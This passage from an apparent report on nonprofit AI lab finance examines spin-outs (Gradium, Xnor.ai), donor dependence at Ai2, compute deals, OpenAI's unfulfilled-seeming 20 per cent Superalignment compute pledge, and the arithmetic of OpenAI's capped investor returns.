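Some of those users are large companies. Nvidia built its PersonaPlex voice model on Moshi, Kyutai co-founder Alexandre Défossez said in Journal du Net's *Kyutai créera plusieurs world models selon les cas d'usage* (2026). He also said that Kyutai's speech synthesis has been reused in the Chinese model family Qwen, and that the French developer Mistral has reused its speech recognition. Companies like these can get more out of a free model than a student or a small charity can, because they already have chips, engineers and customers. When Pérez asked media groups for recordings to train on, they were wary partly because American and Chinese companies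 would benefit too. He told the councillors that this is what open source means.

Ai2 publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), along with its training data, code and evaluation tools, according to GeekWire. The public can use these for free, and outsiders can rebuild a model and study why it behaves as it does, which they could not do with only paid access. People have downloaded Ai2's models and other releases more than 33 million times.

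Open release is also very hard to undo. Once thousands of people have copies of a model, no later board, donor or buyer can take it back, and nobody has to sue to protect it. But release protects only work the lab has already published. OpenAI once prided itself on transparency, but shortly after it set up its company for investors, it released GPT-3, the language model that ChatGPT later grew out of, without its source code, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes as a first for OpenAI. Biderman and other volunteers responded by building an open alternative, and their group became EleutherAI.

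### How spin-outs work

A lab's employment contracts usually give it ownership of what its researchers invent at work. A spin-out that wants to use one of these inventions therefore needs the lab's permission, and the lab can ask for cash, royalties or shares in return.

Suppose a lab licenses a speech model to a spin-out for 10 per cent of the company's shares. The company then raises money three times, and each time the new shares make up a fifth of the total. The lab's stake falls to 8 per cent, then 6.4, then 5.1. If another company buys the spin-out for $200 million, the lab receives about $10 million, and the founders, staff and investors share the other $190 million. The lab exchanged an invention for shares and did not pay out a surplus, so it has not broken the nondistribution constraint. Whether it got a fair price depends on what the invention was worth when the lab licensed it,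 which nobody knew at the time. In the US, a price that was clearly too low could break the private-benefit rule.

If the lab has already released the model under a permissive licence, the company doesn't need the lab's permission to use it. The company may still want an early look at the lab's current work and the people who built the model, though they can resign. The lab has less to bargain with, but it also gives up less, because the company's rivals can use the same model.

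Gradium is a spin-out of this kind. Neil Zeghidour, Laurent Mazaré and Défossez, all Kyutai scientists, started it in September 2025 with Olivier Teboul, a former Google engineer, according to Sifted's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt backs voice AI startup Gradium* (2025). Zeghidour said many companies had adopted Kyutai's free voice models but could not get the quality they needed from them. Gradium sells a finished product and had a dozen paying customers after three months.

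The venture capital firms FirstMark and Eurazeo led Gradium's first funding round, which raised $70 million, and Niel, Saadé and Schmidt also invested. By July 2026 the company had raised more than $100 million, with Nvidia among the new investors, according to Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised it.

Kyutai owns shares in Gradium, and Gradium has access to Kyutai's ongoing research. Sifted does not report how large the stake is or what Kyutai gave for it. Zeghidour argues that the arrangement will help sustain the lab, because training AI is so expensive that a nonprofit is hard to keep going in the long term. If Gradium succeeds, Kyutai could earn income that does not depend on its donors and continue publishing everything.

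Niel, Saadé and Schmidt, however, are now both donors to Kyutai and shareholders in Gradium. They could not take any money out of Kyutai, no matter how successful it was, but they can profit from Gradium, a company built on research that their gifts paid for. This is not improper in itself, since they put in new money and could lose it, but it gives them a reason to favour research that Gradium can sell. Zeghidour told Sifted that a company "was not at all the plan to start with". Pérez had raised the general idea a year before Gradium began, however, telling the Paris councillors that businesses might grow up around Kyutai, returning value to its founders as well as income to the lab.

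At least one of Gradium's founders, Défossez, was still Kyutai's chief exploration officer in June 2026. The terms of Gradium's access to Kyutai's research matter most here. Access six months before publication would give Gradium something valuable that the public does not get, while access on the day of publication would give it little advantage over anyone else who reads the paper. Kyutai could have people with no stake in Gradium set the terms, and could publish them.

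Ai2's best-known spin-out is Xnor.ai, which Ali Farhadi co-founded after joining the institute in 2015. Apple bought it in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, according to GeekWire. The publication calls it one of Ai2's biggest commercial successes but does not report how much Ai2 received. A tenth of the price would have covered more than five months of Ai2's spending in 2021. Farhadi led machine learning work at Apple, then returned to Ai2 as chief executive in 2023.

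More recent spin-out income is easier to trace. The AI2 Incubator, which helps people start AI companies, began inside the institute and became a separate organisation in 2022, but Ai2 has kept stakes in companies linked to it. On its 2024 tax return, Ai2 reported almost $10 million in taxable gains from two affiliated companies, AI2 Holdings and AI2 Incubator Partners. That was far more than it earned from licences, but equal to only about 5 per cent of that year's gifts. Its remaining stakes in those two companies and in two other incubator companies were worth $3.8 million.

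Federal law may also limit how much of a spin-out Ai2 can keep. Ai2 has filed its tax returns as a private foundation since 2023, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it is subject to the federal limit on business holdings.

### Dependence on donors

A lab without investors can turn down profitable work and give away what it makes because nobody can demand a return. Peter Clark, Ai2's interim chief executive, said on Ai2's website in May 2026 that nonprofit status lets researchers work on problems that do not bring quick returns. But a lab that relies on one donor has to persuade that donor to keep funding it, and the donor may change its mind about the lab's purpose.

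After Paul Allen's death, his estate supported Ai2. The institute's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on his instructions. GeekWire reports that the fund used to give Ai2 an overall annual budget but now judges individual proposals. According to The Decoder, the fund prefers practical uses of AI to expensive research on frontier models.

Farhadi resigned in March 2026 to work on AI at the largest scale, and the chief operating officer left too. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether such work was the best use of donations. Microsoft then hired some of Ai2's leading researchers, including Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who led OLMo, Ai2's open language model. Hilf said all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded,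 and Clark has said open models remain fundamental to Ai2's work.

The fund did nothing wrong, and it may be right about where the money does most good. But because tools for conservation or climate science fit Ai2's purpose as well as language models do, that purpose did not protect the work on language models. The fund influenced what the lab worked on by supplying the money, much as shareholders might have, though it pushed for what it thought most useful rather than what sold best.

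Ai2 has found other supporters. The NSF and Nvidia award is worth about $30 million a year for five years, roughly a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024, and part of it comes as infrastructure instead of cash, according to GeekWire. In November 2026 Ai2 announced that Google's charitable arm was funding a new generation of its climate models. Corporate donors also have their own interests. Nvidia gains when more people use open models because it sells the chips used to train and run them. Kyutai's donors also gain from its work. CMA CGM has used Kyutai's technology to turn newspaper articles into audio, and Iliad owns Scaleway, which supplies the lab's computing power.

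Donor-funded labs also struggle to keep their staff, because they cannot offer shares. Pérez said that Google and Facebook offer new PhD graduates enormous pay packages, including shares that Kyutai cannot match. Biderman said that researchers who left EleutherAI for companies such as OpenAI and Google tripled or quadrupled their pay. Farhadi left Ai2 even though it paid him $2.1 million in 2024. A researcher who leaves takes years of donor-funded experience to a new employer, which, unlike a spin-out, gives the lab no shares in return.

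Smaller labs can still lead in fields such as voice AI, where a good idea can make up for a shortage of chips. Eight people built Moshi in six months, while Pérez said that OpenAI had spent two years on a comparable voice system with a team of 80. Smaller labs cannot lead in training the largest general-purpose models, and a lab that wants to try will need investors or a very rich donor. Ai2 had a rich donor, but it had only about six weeks' spending in reserve at the end of 2024, so it could not have disagreed with that donor for long.

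## How can computing power be tied to the mission?

A lab that trains AI models can depend as heavily on its compute supplier as on a donor. The supplier sets conditions before the lab gets any chips, and the lab's managers then decide how to use the chips. A promise to use compute for the mission therefore has to withstand pressure from both inside and outside the lab.

### What suppliers want in return

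A lab that buys chips can use them for anything, because the seller asks only for payment. But the lab must pay up front, house and power the machines, and replace them when faster ones come out. Renting from a cloud company avoids this, though a lab usually has to commit to a minimum spend to get a good price. Cloud companies also give young labs credits for their services, which the labs cannot use to pay salaries or rent from a rival cloud. By the time the credits run out, the lab's software and data are on that company's machines.

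OpenAI's first suppliers of computing power wanted publicity. In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to a Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire found in court filings. OpenAI later valued Amazon's help at $1.8 million, so it probably used little of that computing before it left Amazon. Altman told Musk that Amazon had become difficult about the terms, especially the marketing commitments.

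Microsoft then offered OpenAI $60 million in credits for $10 million if it would also "evangelize" Microsoft's Azure cloud, GeekWire reports. Musk replied that the proposal made him nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition. Accounts of the final price differ. In the emails GeekWire describes, Microsoft was willing to go ahead for $50 million without conditions, while Sherwood News reports that OpenAI paid $10 million for the $60 million in credits. The $10 million price fits better with OpenAI's own estimate that Microsoft's credits and discounts were worth at least $50 million.

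Microsoft expected to gain even without the condition. Its slides described OpenAI as a chance to win a well-known customer from Amazon and to create a "halo effect" for Azure's new AI chips. But in August 2017 Altman asked for far more computing power, worth about $300 million at list prices, to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. The Microsoft executive Jason Zander thought the project would help Azure but refused to "take a complete bath" for it, and OpenAI went to Google instead.

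When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019, it received the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. According to an internal OpenAI memo, major decisions, such as changing the company's structure or merging it, also needed the consent of investors who had put in most of the money. Microsoft had put in 85 per cent, so it had an effective veto. Three years earlier, OpenAI had refused to advertise Microsoft's Azure cloud service in exchange for a discount.

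### Chips with a purpose attached

Ai2's 2025 award from the NSF and Nvidia shows how a supplier can tie computing power to a public purpose. Nvidia's contribution includes its HGX B300 systems and the software to run AI on them (Wells, *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*). A cloud company, Cirrascale, manages the machines, which, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), were coming into use in May 2026.

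In return, Ai2 must build fully open models for American scientists, and the project has pledged to offer its models and software to researchers at little or no cost. The award also supports research teams at four universities. The NSF provides its part through a research infrastructure programme, under a cooperative agreement, a type of federal award in which the agency stays involved in the work. While the award lasts, Ai2's board cannot move the NSF's money from language models into conservation tools, a change that Ai2's charitable purpose alone would not prevent.

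Ai2 argues that open work gets more out of each chip. It estimates that, in some cases, 82 per cent of the effort of training a model goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. Companies usually keep the results of these experiments private, so other labs have to repeat them. If Ai2 publishes its results, other labs can skip those experiments. How much compute this saves depends on how many labs would otherwise have run the same experiments, which Ai2's figure does not measure.

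The whole award, $152 million over five years, is small by the standards of the leading companies. OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 come to about that much every 27 hours.

### Public programmes

Labs too small to attract an award like Ai2's can apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), through which US agencies and companies lend computing power to researchers. It began as a pilot in January 2024. The NSF, which leads it, says it has supported more than 800 research projects and has more than 25 private-sector partners.

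Nonprofits may apply for computing power through NAIRR, and AI safety is one of its priority fields, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Reviewers decide on applications every month, and successful projects get compute for 12 months. The conditions are mild. Under an early set of NAIRR Pilot instructions, applicants could expect to publish their results, let the programme post a project summary online, and send in two short updates and a three-page final report. No supplier gets a licence to the work or a say in how the lab is run. But a lab can't plan several years of research around a 12-month award, and some partners set their own rules on who may use their machines.

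*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The money pays for a national website, user support and coordination, while federal agencies, universities and companies still provide the computing. The NSF has also announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional hubs. It will pay for coordination and training, and states, universities, philanthropists and companies will pool their resources to build and run the machines.

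Senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish the resource in law, but the resource still had no permanent status in September, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. It is also not meant for training frontier models. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said the agency would be "priced out" of the most powerful computing and would aim for the level below, as FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reports. That level is enough for a nonprofit to study existing models or train small ones.

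### Ways to commit compute

A lab that already has compute can reserve a share of it for safety or public-interest work. It has to decide what total the share is measured against, how long the commitment lasts and which work counts. It also needs a unit that reflects what the chips can do. A thousand new chips can do far more than a thousand old ones, so a lab that counts only chips could give its safety team the oldest machines and still meet its target. When the chips are available matters too, because a researcher who needs 500 chips for three weeks can't do much with a few spare hours each night.

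A lab can have an allocation committee settle disputes over its chips, much as NAIRR uses reviewers. The committee will protect the mission only if its members can order the lab to move compute, not just recommend it, and do not report to the executives whose products need the same chips. In a nonprofit lab, the board could appoint the members.

A donor can also write restrictions into a gift, as the NSF did with Ai2's award. Someone outside the lab can then withhold the next instalment if the lab breaks them. But as with restricted money, the lab can cancel out the gift by moving its own chips from safety to products, unless the donor requires it to keep giving safety as much of its own computing power as before.

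Published accounts of computing use would let outsiders check any of these promises. Measuring usage is fairly easy, because a lab that shares chips between teams already needs records of who used them and for how long. Classifying the work is harder. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20 per cent to the compute cost of whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If a lab counted such monitoring towards a target for safety research, it could get closer to the target without running any extra experiments. An auditor would need a written definition of safety research and permission to check a sample of computing jobs against it.

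### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI tried reserving a share of its computing power, with none of the other safeguards. In July 2023, it promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend even when the systems are much smarter than people (*Introducing Superalignment*). A new Superalignment team would lead the work under Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

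OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after both leaders resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team's compute came out of OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

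Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources agreed on the shortfall but not entirely on its cause. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence in the company. Another said the team had struggled from the beginning.

In 2024 Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was providing. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that OpenAI replied that it would continue to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Altman then posted that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

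OpenAI is right that it never promised all of the compute to one team. In its 2023 announcement, it called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But the promise was for superintelligence alignment, which the same announcement distinguished from work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. Counting all safety work towards the 20 per cent makes the promise much easier to keep.

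The four years also do not end until July 2027, so Kahn's reporting does not prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise. OpenAI even had a good reason to provide most of the compute late, because the plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it at scale with vast amounts of compute. But if OpenAI was following such a schedule, it does not seem to have told the team. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever explained whether the promise meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until the fourth year.

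A lawsuit to enforce the promise would probably have failed. OpenAI made it in a recruitment announcement, not in a contract with a donor or another organisation. The researchers were employees whom OpenAI could reassign. An attorney general would also have had a weak case, because research on new models fell within OpenAI's broad purpose and the announcement did not legally set any chips aside.

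The nonprofit's board had the power to order OpenAI to provide the compute, because in 2023 it controlled the whole business. But it would have needed to know how OpenAI was using its chips, and OpenAI had not committed to reporting this to anyone. The board was not well informed even about much bigger matters. According to testimony that GeekWire describes, two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned from screenshots on social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT.

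### Why it matters which compute a lab promises

The words "secured to date" also made the promise much smaller than it sounded. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips when it makes a similar pledge, the number then triples every year, and all the chips are equally fast. Tripling is plausible for a frontier lab, since OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 were about three times its 2025 compute budget.

| Chips in use | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of four-year total |
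|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lab | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 100% |
| 20% of all chips, each year | 200 | 600 | 1,800 | 5,400 | 20% |
| 20% of the original chips, each year | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 2% |
| 5% of the original chips, each year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.5% |

A headline could describe all three promises as "20 per cent of our compute", but the most generous would give safety researchers 40 times as much as the least generous. A share of all compute and a share of the original compute both start at 200 chips, so the researchers might not notice the difference in the first year. By the fourth year, a share of all compute gives them 5,400 chips, while a share of the original compute still gives them 200, less than 1 per cent of the lab's total.

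The general formula is short. If a lab promises a share *s* of its original capacity for *n* years, and its capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, the real share over the whole period is:

*s* × *n* ÷ (1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*ⁿ⁻¹)

If a lab sets aside 20 per cent of its starting capacity for four years and its capacity triples each year, the real share over the whole period is 2 per cent (0.8 ÷ 40). If capacity only doubles each year, the share is about 5 per cent (0.8 ÷ 15). It stays at 20 per cent only if the lab's capacity does not grow.

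A growing lab also has a reason to delay, because the same commitment takes a smaller share of its chips each year. Under the least generous version, the lab owes the equivalent of 200 chips running for one year. That would take a fifth of its chips in the first year but 0.7 per cent in the fourth. If OpenAI has grown at this rate and meant this version, it could deliver the full amount between December 2026 and July 2027 with 1 to 2 per cent of its chips, even if it had provided nothing before.

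Promising a share of all future compute also has problems. The Superalignment team had about 25 people, who might not have found a good use for 27 times as many chips by the fourth year. Much of a growing lab's new compute also goes to serving customers, and a lab that had to reserve a fifth of it might be unable to afford the chips. A more practical promise would cover a share of the compute a lab uses for research, with a guaranteed minimum that managers could not cut in a bad quarter. The lab would then have to define research as carefully as safety, because it could otherwise reduce its obligation by counting research as product development.

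### The OpenAI Foundation's right to free resources

Since the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit has had a contractual right to resources, which the Superalignment team lacked. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group must sign a support and services agreement to provide the OpenAI Foundation, free of charge, with the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably requires for its mission. Delaware's attorney general secured a similar commitment, according to State AG Report's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.

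The California memorandum lists research, intellectual property, AI models, software tools, operational support and employees. The list omits computing power but is not exhaustive, and the company has to use computing power whenever it runs a model for the foundation. If the foundation wanted to test OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour, it could reasonably ask for access to them and for engineers to help. The company could much more easily dispute a request for a fifth of its chips, because both sides must act reasonably and the memorandum sets no amount.

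If the two sides disagree, the foundation's board decides what the foundation reasonably needs. The company also cannot end the agreement without the foundation's written consent. These are strong terms, as few nonprofits can settle a dispute with a supplier in their own favour, but the foundation's board has to be willing to make demands. In September 2026 every member except Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If one of these shared directors asked for more chips for the foundation, they would be taking them from a company they also help to run.

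The attorney general can go to court in San Francisco over a breach of the memorandum. But outsiders can't judge whether there has been a breach, because the agreement is not public. They don't know whether it mentions compute, how the foundation makes a request, whether the foundation has ever made one or how much the company has provided. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" on this term, mainly because it found no sign that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. That is a reason to ask questions, but it isn't evidence that the company has refused anything, since the foundation may not have asked.

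The group wants OpenAI to publish specific numbers for the money, staff and technology it provides for safety oversight, so that the public can compare them from year to year. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, but the report need not include those numbers. The attorney general's office can ask for them at its regular meetings with OpenAI, but the memorandum does not require either side to publish the answer.

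## How does a cap on investor returns work, and does it change behaviour?

The OpenAI Foundation gained its contractual right to free staff and software in October 2025. For the six years before that, OpenAI capped investors' and employees' returns, and the nonprofit's main economic right was its claim on everything above those caps. OpenAI called its business a "capped-profit" company.

### OpenAI's structure from 2019 to 2025

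The nonprofit's board controlled the company, OpenAI LP, which began in March 2019 with about 100 staff. Investors and employees were limited partners, who had a claim on payouts but did not manage the business. OpenAI had each partner sign an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if the partner lost their whole stake. It put this warning in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork.

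OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps later, as the risk fell. It defended the high cap by predicting that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors and staff.

The nonprofit's board also decided when to make payouts. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including every payout to investors and employees. Three of the eight directors in 2019 worked for the company, and a fourth, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation that invested in the first round.

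The directors without financial stakes soon had to share control over payouts with Microsoft. GeekWire reports that the veto Microsoft gained with its 2019 investment also covered payouts to partners. The board could still refuse to pay investors, but it needed Microsoft's agreement to pay them or the nonprofit.

OpenAI later ran the business through a limited liability company, OpenAI Global. The legal scholar Gad Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that the owners of such a company can rewrite or remove its managers' usual duties by contract. This made it easy to bind OpenAI Global to the nonprofit's mission.

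### The arithmetic of a cap

In the simplest kind of return cap, an investor receives the smaller of two amounts:

payout = min(share of distributions × total distributed, cap multiple × sum invested)

An investor receives a share of the company's distributions, the money it pays out to people who hold stakes in it, up to a cap fixed on the day the investor signs. The investor's share grows as the company pays out more. Once that share exceeds the cap, the nonprofit takes the difference.

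Suppose a lab raises $10 million in its first round, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, and $200 million in its second, with a cap of 10 times. The first group of investors is entitled to 20 per cent of distributions, up to $1 billion, and the second to 80 per cent, up to $2 billion. The nonprofit receives only the excess above these caps.

| Total paid out ($ million) | First-round investors | Second-round investors | Nonprofit |
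|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |

The nonprofit receives nothing until total distributions pass $2.5 billion, almost 12 times what the lab raised. At that point the second-round investors have reached their cap, so the nonprofit receives 80 cents of every further dollar until the total reaches $5 billion, and everything after that.

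The contract could instead send the second group's unused 80 per cent to the first group until that group also reached its cap. The nonprofit would then receive nothing until the lab had paid out $3 billion, the sum of the two caps, and everything after that. Once the lab had paid out $5 billion, the nonprofit would have $2 billion under either arrangement, so the order of payment matters most to the nonprofit if the company is only moderately successful.

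Real contracts can be more complicated, with the investor's share of profits changing over time. The technology writer M.G. Siegler describes Microsoft as having rights to 75 per cent of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and 49 per cent after that.

### How high the caps were

OpenAI's cap of 100 times the amount invested drew criticism on the day the company announced it. TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion, and suggested that 10 or 20 times might have been enough to attract investors.

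Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, also questioned the cap. According to GeekWire, she wrote to colleagues in July 2019, days before Microsoft announced its first investment, that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies, so she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Weiss cites a rumour that Microsoft's cap on this first $1 billion was 20 times the investment, or $20 billion.

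At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about his earlier testimony that OpenAI would not break its promises as long as it capped investors' profits. Musk answered that it depended on how high the cap was, and that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

The same trial revealed the figures. Each holder had a "target redemption amount", and anything left after OpenAI had paid all of these would go to the nonprofit, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. A holder could receive no more than its target, so the target worked as a cap, although some press reports treated Microsoft's as a forecast or a goal. The University of Michigan's figures support this reading, since it invested $20 million in an early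 round and had a target of $2 billion, exactly 100 times as much, according to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*.

| Holder | Contribution | Target | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft | about $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |
| The OpenAI nonprofit | intellectual property valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 |
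| All holders | | $275 billion | |

OpenAI lowered its multiples, as it had said it would. If the rumour about Microsoft's first $1 billion is right, the other $12 billion had an average multiple of only 6. But Microsoft invested so much that its total cap was still far larger than the early investors'. Those listed in the trial exhibit put in $133 million between them, including $50 million each from Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation. Even if they all had a multiple of 100, their caps came to $13.3 billion, about a seventh of Microsoft's.

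David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, objected that the nonprofit's target was only about 2 per cent of the $275 billion, while Microsoft's was a third. He asked whether Microsoft's contribution was 15 times as important. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered similar criticism by saying that Microsoft could also have ended up with nothing.

Schizer's percentage understates the nonprofit's stake, because the nonprofit was also entitled to everything above $275 billion. If OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion on these terms, the nonprofit would have received about $731 billion. The value of that right depended on whether OpenAI would ever pay out more than $275 billion, and on whether that threshold would stay the same.

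### Reinvestment and rising caps

Investors in OpenAI could not insist on a payout. Aestas, LLC (2023) was a company whose members held stakes in OpenAI's business, and the first page of its operating agreement warned them that the business might never make a profit. OpenAI could spend any or all of its cash flow on research and related expenses "without any obligation to the Members".

The freedom to reinvest protects the mission from the first dollar, while a cap has no effect until investors have received a great deal of money. The two also work well together. If the cap is a fixed sum, investors who wait longer for it earn a lower annual return, while the nonprofit, which owns everything above the cap, gains if the reinvested money makes the business more valuable.

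Holders could get cash without a distribution by selling their stakes. Under the Aestas agreement, the company's manager could organise sales of vested stakes, choosing the buyers, the price and how much each holder could sell. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion worth of shares in one such sale, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. The buyers paid the sellers, so the nonprofit received nothing from such a sale. A cap can still hold down the price, because under the Aestas agreement a buyer generally took on the stake's economic terms, and a sensible buyer would not pay more than the stake could ever return.

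Investors who may have to wait decades have good reason to dislike a fixed cap. A hundredfold return equals 58 per cent a year if it arrives after 10 years and 26 per cent a year after 20. Microsoft's sevenfold return would equal about 22 per cent a year after 10 years and 10 per cent after 20, which is low for such a risky investment.

In 2023, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to raise its caps by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change it had not announced. Evidence from the trial later supported the reports, at least for Microsoft's cap. According to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’*, jurors saw a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told its board about the $92 billion and a 20 per cent annual increase from 2025. Luciano-Adams reports that the target would also rise with inflation and the increases would continue until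 Microsoft had received the full amount.

If a 20 per cent annual rise applied to the first round, the cap would grow from 100 times the investment to 120 times after one year, 249 times after five and 619 times after ten (100 × 1.2¹⁰). An investor who put in $10 million could then receive up to $6.19 billion instead of $1 billion. Musk's lawyer pointed out that Microsoft's $92 billion cap would more than double in less than four years.

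Schizer testified that these increases would come out of the nonprofit's residual. Suppose OpenAI paid out $600 billion in total. With the targets fixed at $275 billion, the nonprofit would receive $325 billion. If the investors' targets had first risen by 20 per cent four times, it would receive only about $36 billion, almost 90 per cent less, even before any adjustment for inflation.

A rising cap also shifts more of the cost of delay onto the nonprofit, whereas investors bear most of it under a fixed cap. The first 20 per cent increase on all the investors' targets would add about $54 billion to the claims ahead of the nonprofit. That is about four times OpenAI's revenue for 2025, so OpenAI could not have paid investors fast enough to stop their claims from growing. The nonprofit's board would know that each year spent on caution, or on research that led to no product, increased the amount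 investors had to receive before the nonprofit was paid.

### Whether a cap changes what investors want

Weiss finds two purposes for the caps in OpenAI's own statements. The first is to share wealth, so that most of the value OpenAI creates benefits everyone. The second is to change incentives, so that investors and employees favour an approach that "balances commerciality with safety and sustainability". He mainly criticises the second purpose.

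A cap is said to change incentives because most people will give up some money for the public good, but not an unlimited amount. Someone who stands to make another $50 million from a rushed product may ignore its dangers. If they have already reached their cap, they gain nothing by rushing and can more easily follow their conscience. Weiss accepts that a cap helps in this situation, provided it is low enough to matter and the investor's main reward comes from the capped stake.

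He doubts the second condition, because the biggest investors in AI are often technology companies with other reasons to invest. Deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7 per cent of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture capital arms that Weiss cites, only 11 per cent put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to technology or new demand for the parent company's products. A cap on distributions does not limit these strategic gains.

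Insiders can also profit by doing business with the lab. Weiss gives the example of Sam Altman, who reportedly held stakes in the fusion company Helion and the website Reddit while OpenAI was doing business or in talks with them. Even on fair terms, such a deal gives the insider income that the cap does not cover.

Microsoft fits Weiss's argument well. Hood expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling cloud computing than from its capped return if OpenAI succeeded. In an April 2022 email, Nadella feared that Microsoft would become "the next IBM", overtaken by a supplier it had helped to create. A company with that fear would want OpenAI's technology quickly, whatever the limit on its payout.

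Microsoft pressed OpenAI for commercial results. Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman called a target of $100 million in revenue important for keeping Microsoft's investment coming. Microsoft's next investment was worth as much as $10 billion. When Altman asked in January 2023 when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, Nadella answered that sooner was best. Altman was also keen to please Microsoft, and had written to the company in 2021 that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

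This evidence shows that a capped investor can push hard for revenue, but not how Microsoft would have behaved without a cap. Microsoft was tens of billions of dollars below its cap, so even an investor interested only in distributions would have done the same.

The caps also seem to have done little to weaken employees' financial interest in the company. When almost all of them threatened to leave after the board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft estimated that hiring them and matching their pay and unvested stakes would cost about $25 billion. Loyalty to Altman and distrust of the board probably mattered too, but people with that much at stake had a strong reason to keep the company going as it was.

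### Romeo, Juliette and a safety feature

Weiss also objects that a cap can lead an investor to oppose a safety measure that would make the company more valuable. He imagines a startup called Alpha, with an expected sale value of $100 million, owned equally by Romeo and Juliette. Romeo's payout is capped, with any excess going to a nonprofit, and Juliette's is not. Either can veto safety decisions.

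Alpha's managers propose a safety feature that would benefit society. It has a 50 per cent chance of raising the sale value to $120 million, for example by preventing lawsuits, and an equal chance of lowering it to $90 million because it costs more than it saves. On average, the feature adds $5 million to the sale value and $2.5 million to Juliette's half. She therefore supports it even if she cares only about money, but Romeo's view depends on his cap.

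| Romeo's cap | Without the feature | If the feature loses money | If the feature pays off | Romeo's average change | Nonprofit's average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5m | $5m | $5m | 0 | +$2.5m |
| $50 million | $50m | $45m | $50m | −$2.5m | +$5m |
| $500 million | $50m | $45m | $60m | +$2.5m | 0 |

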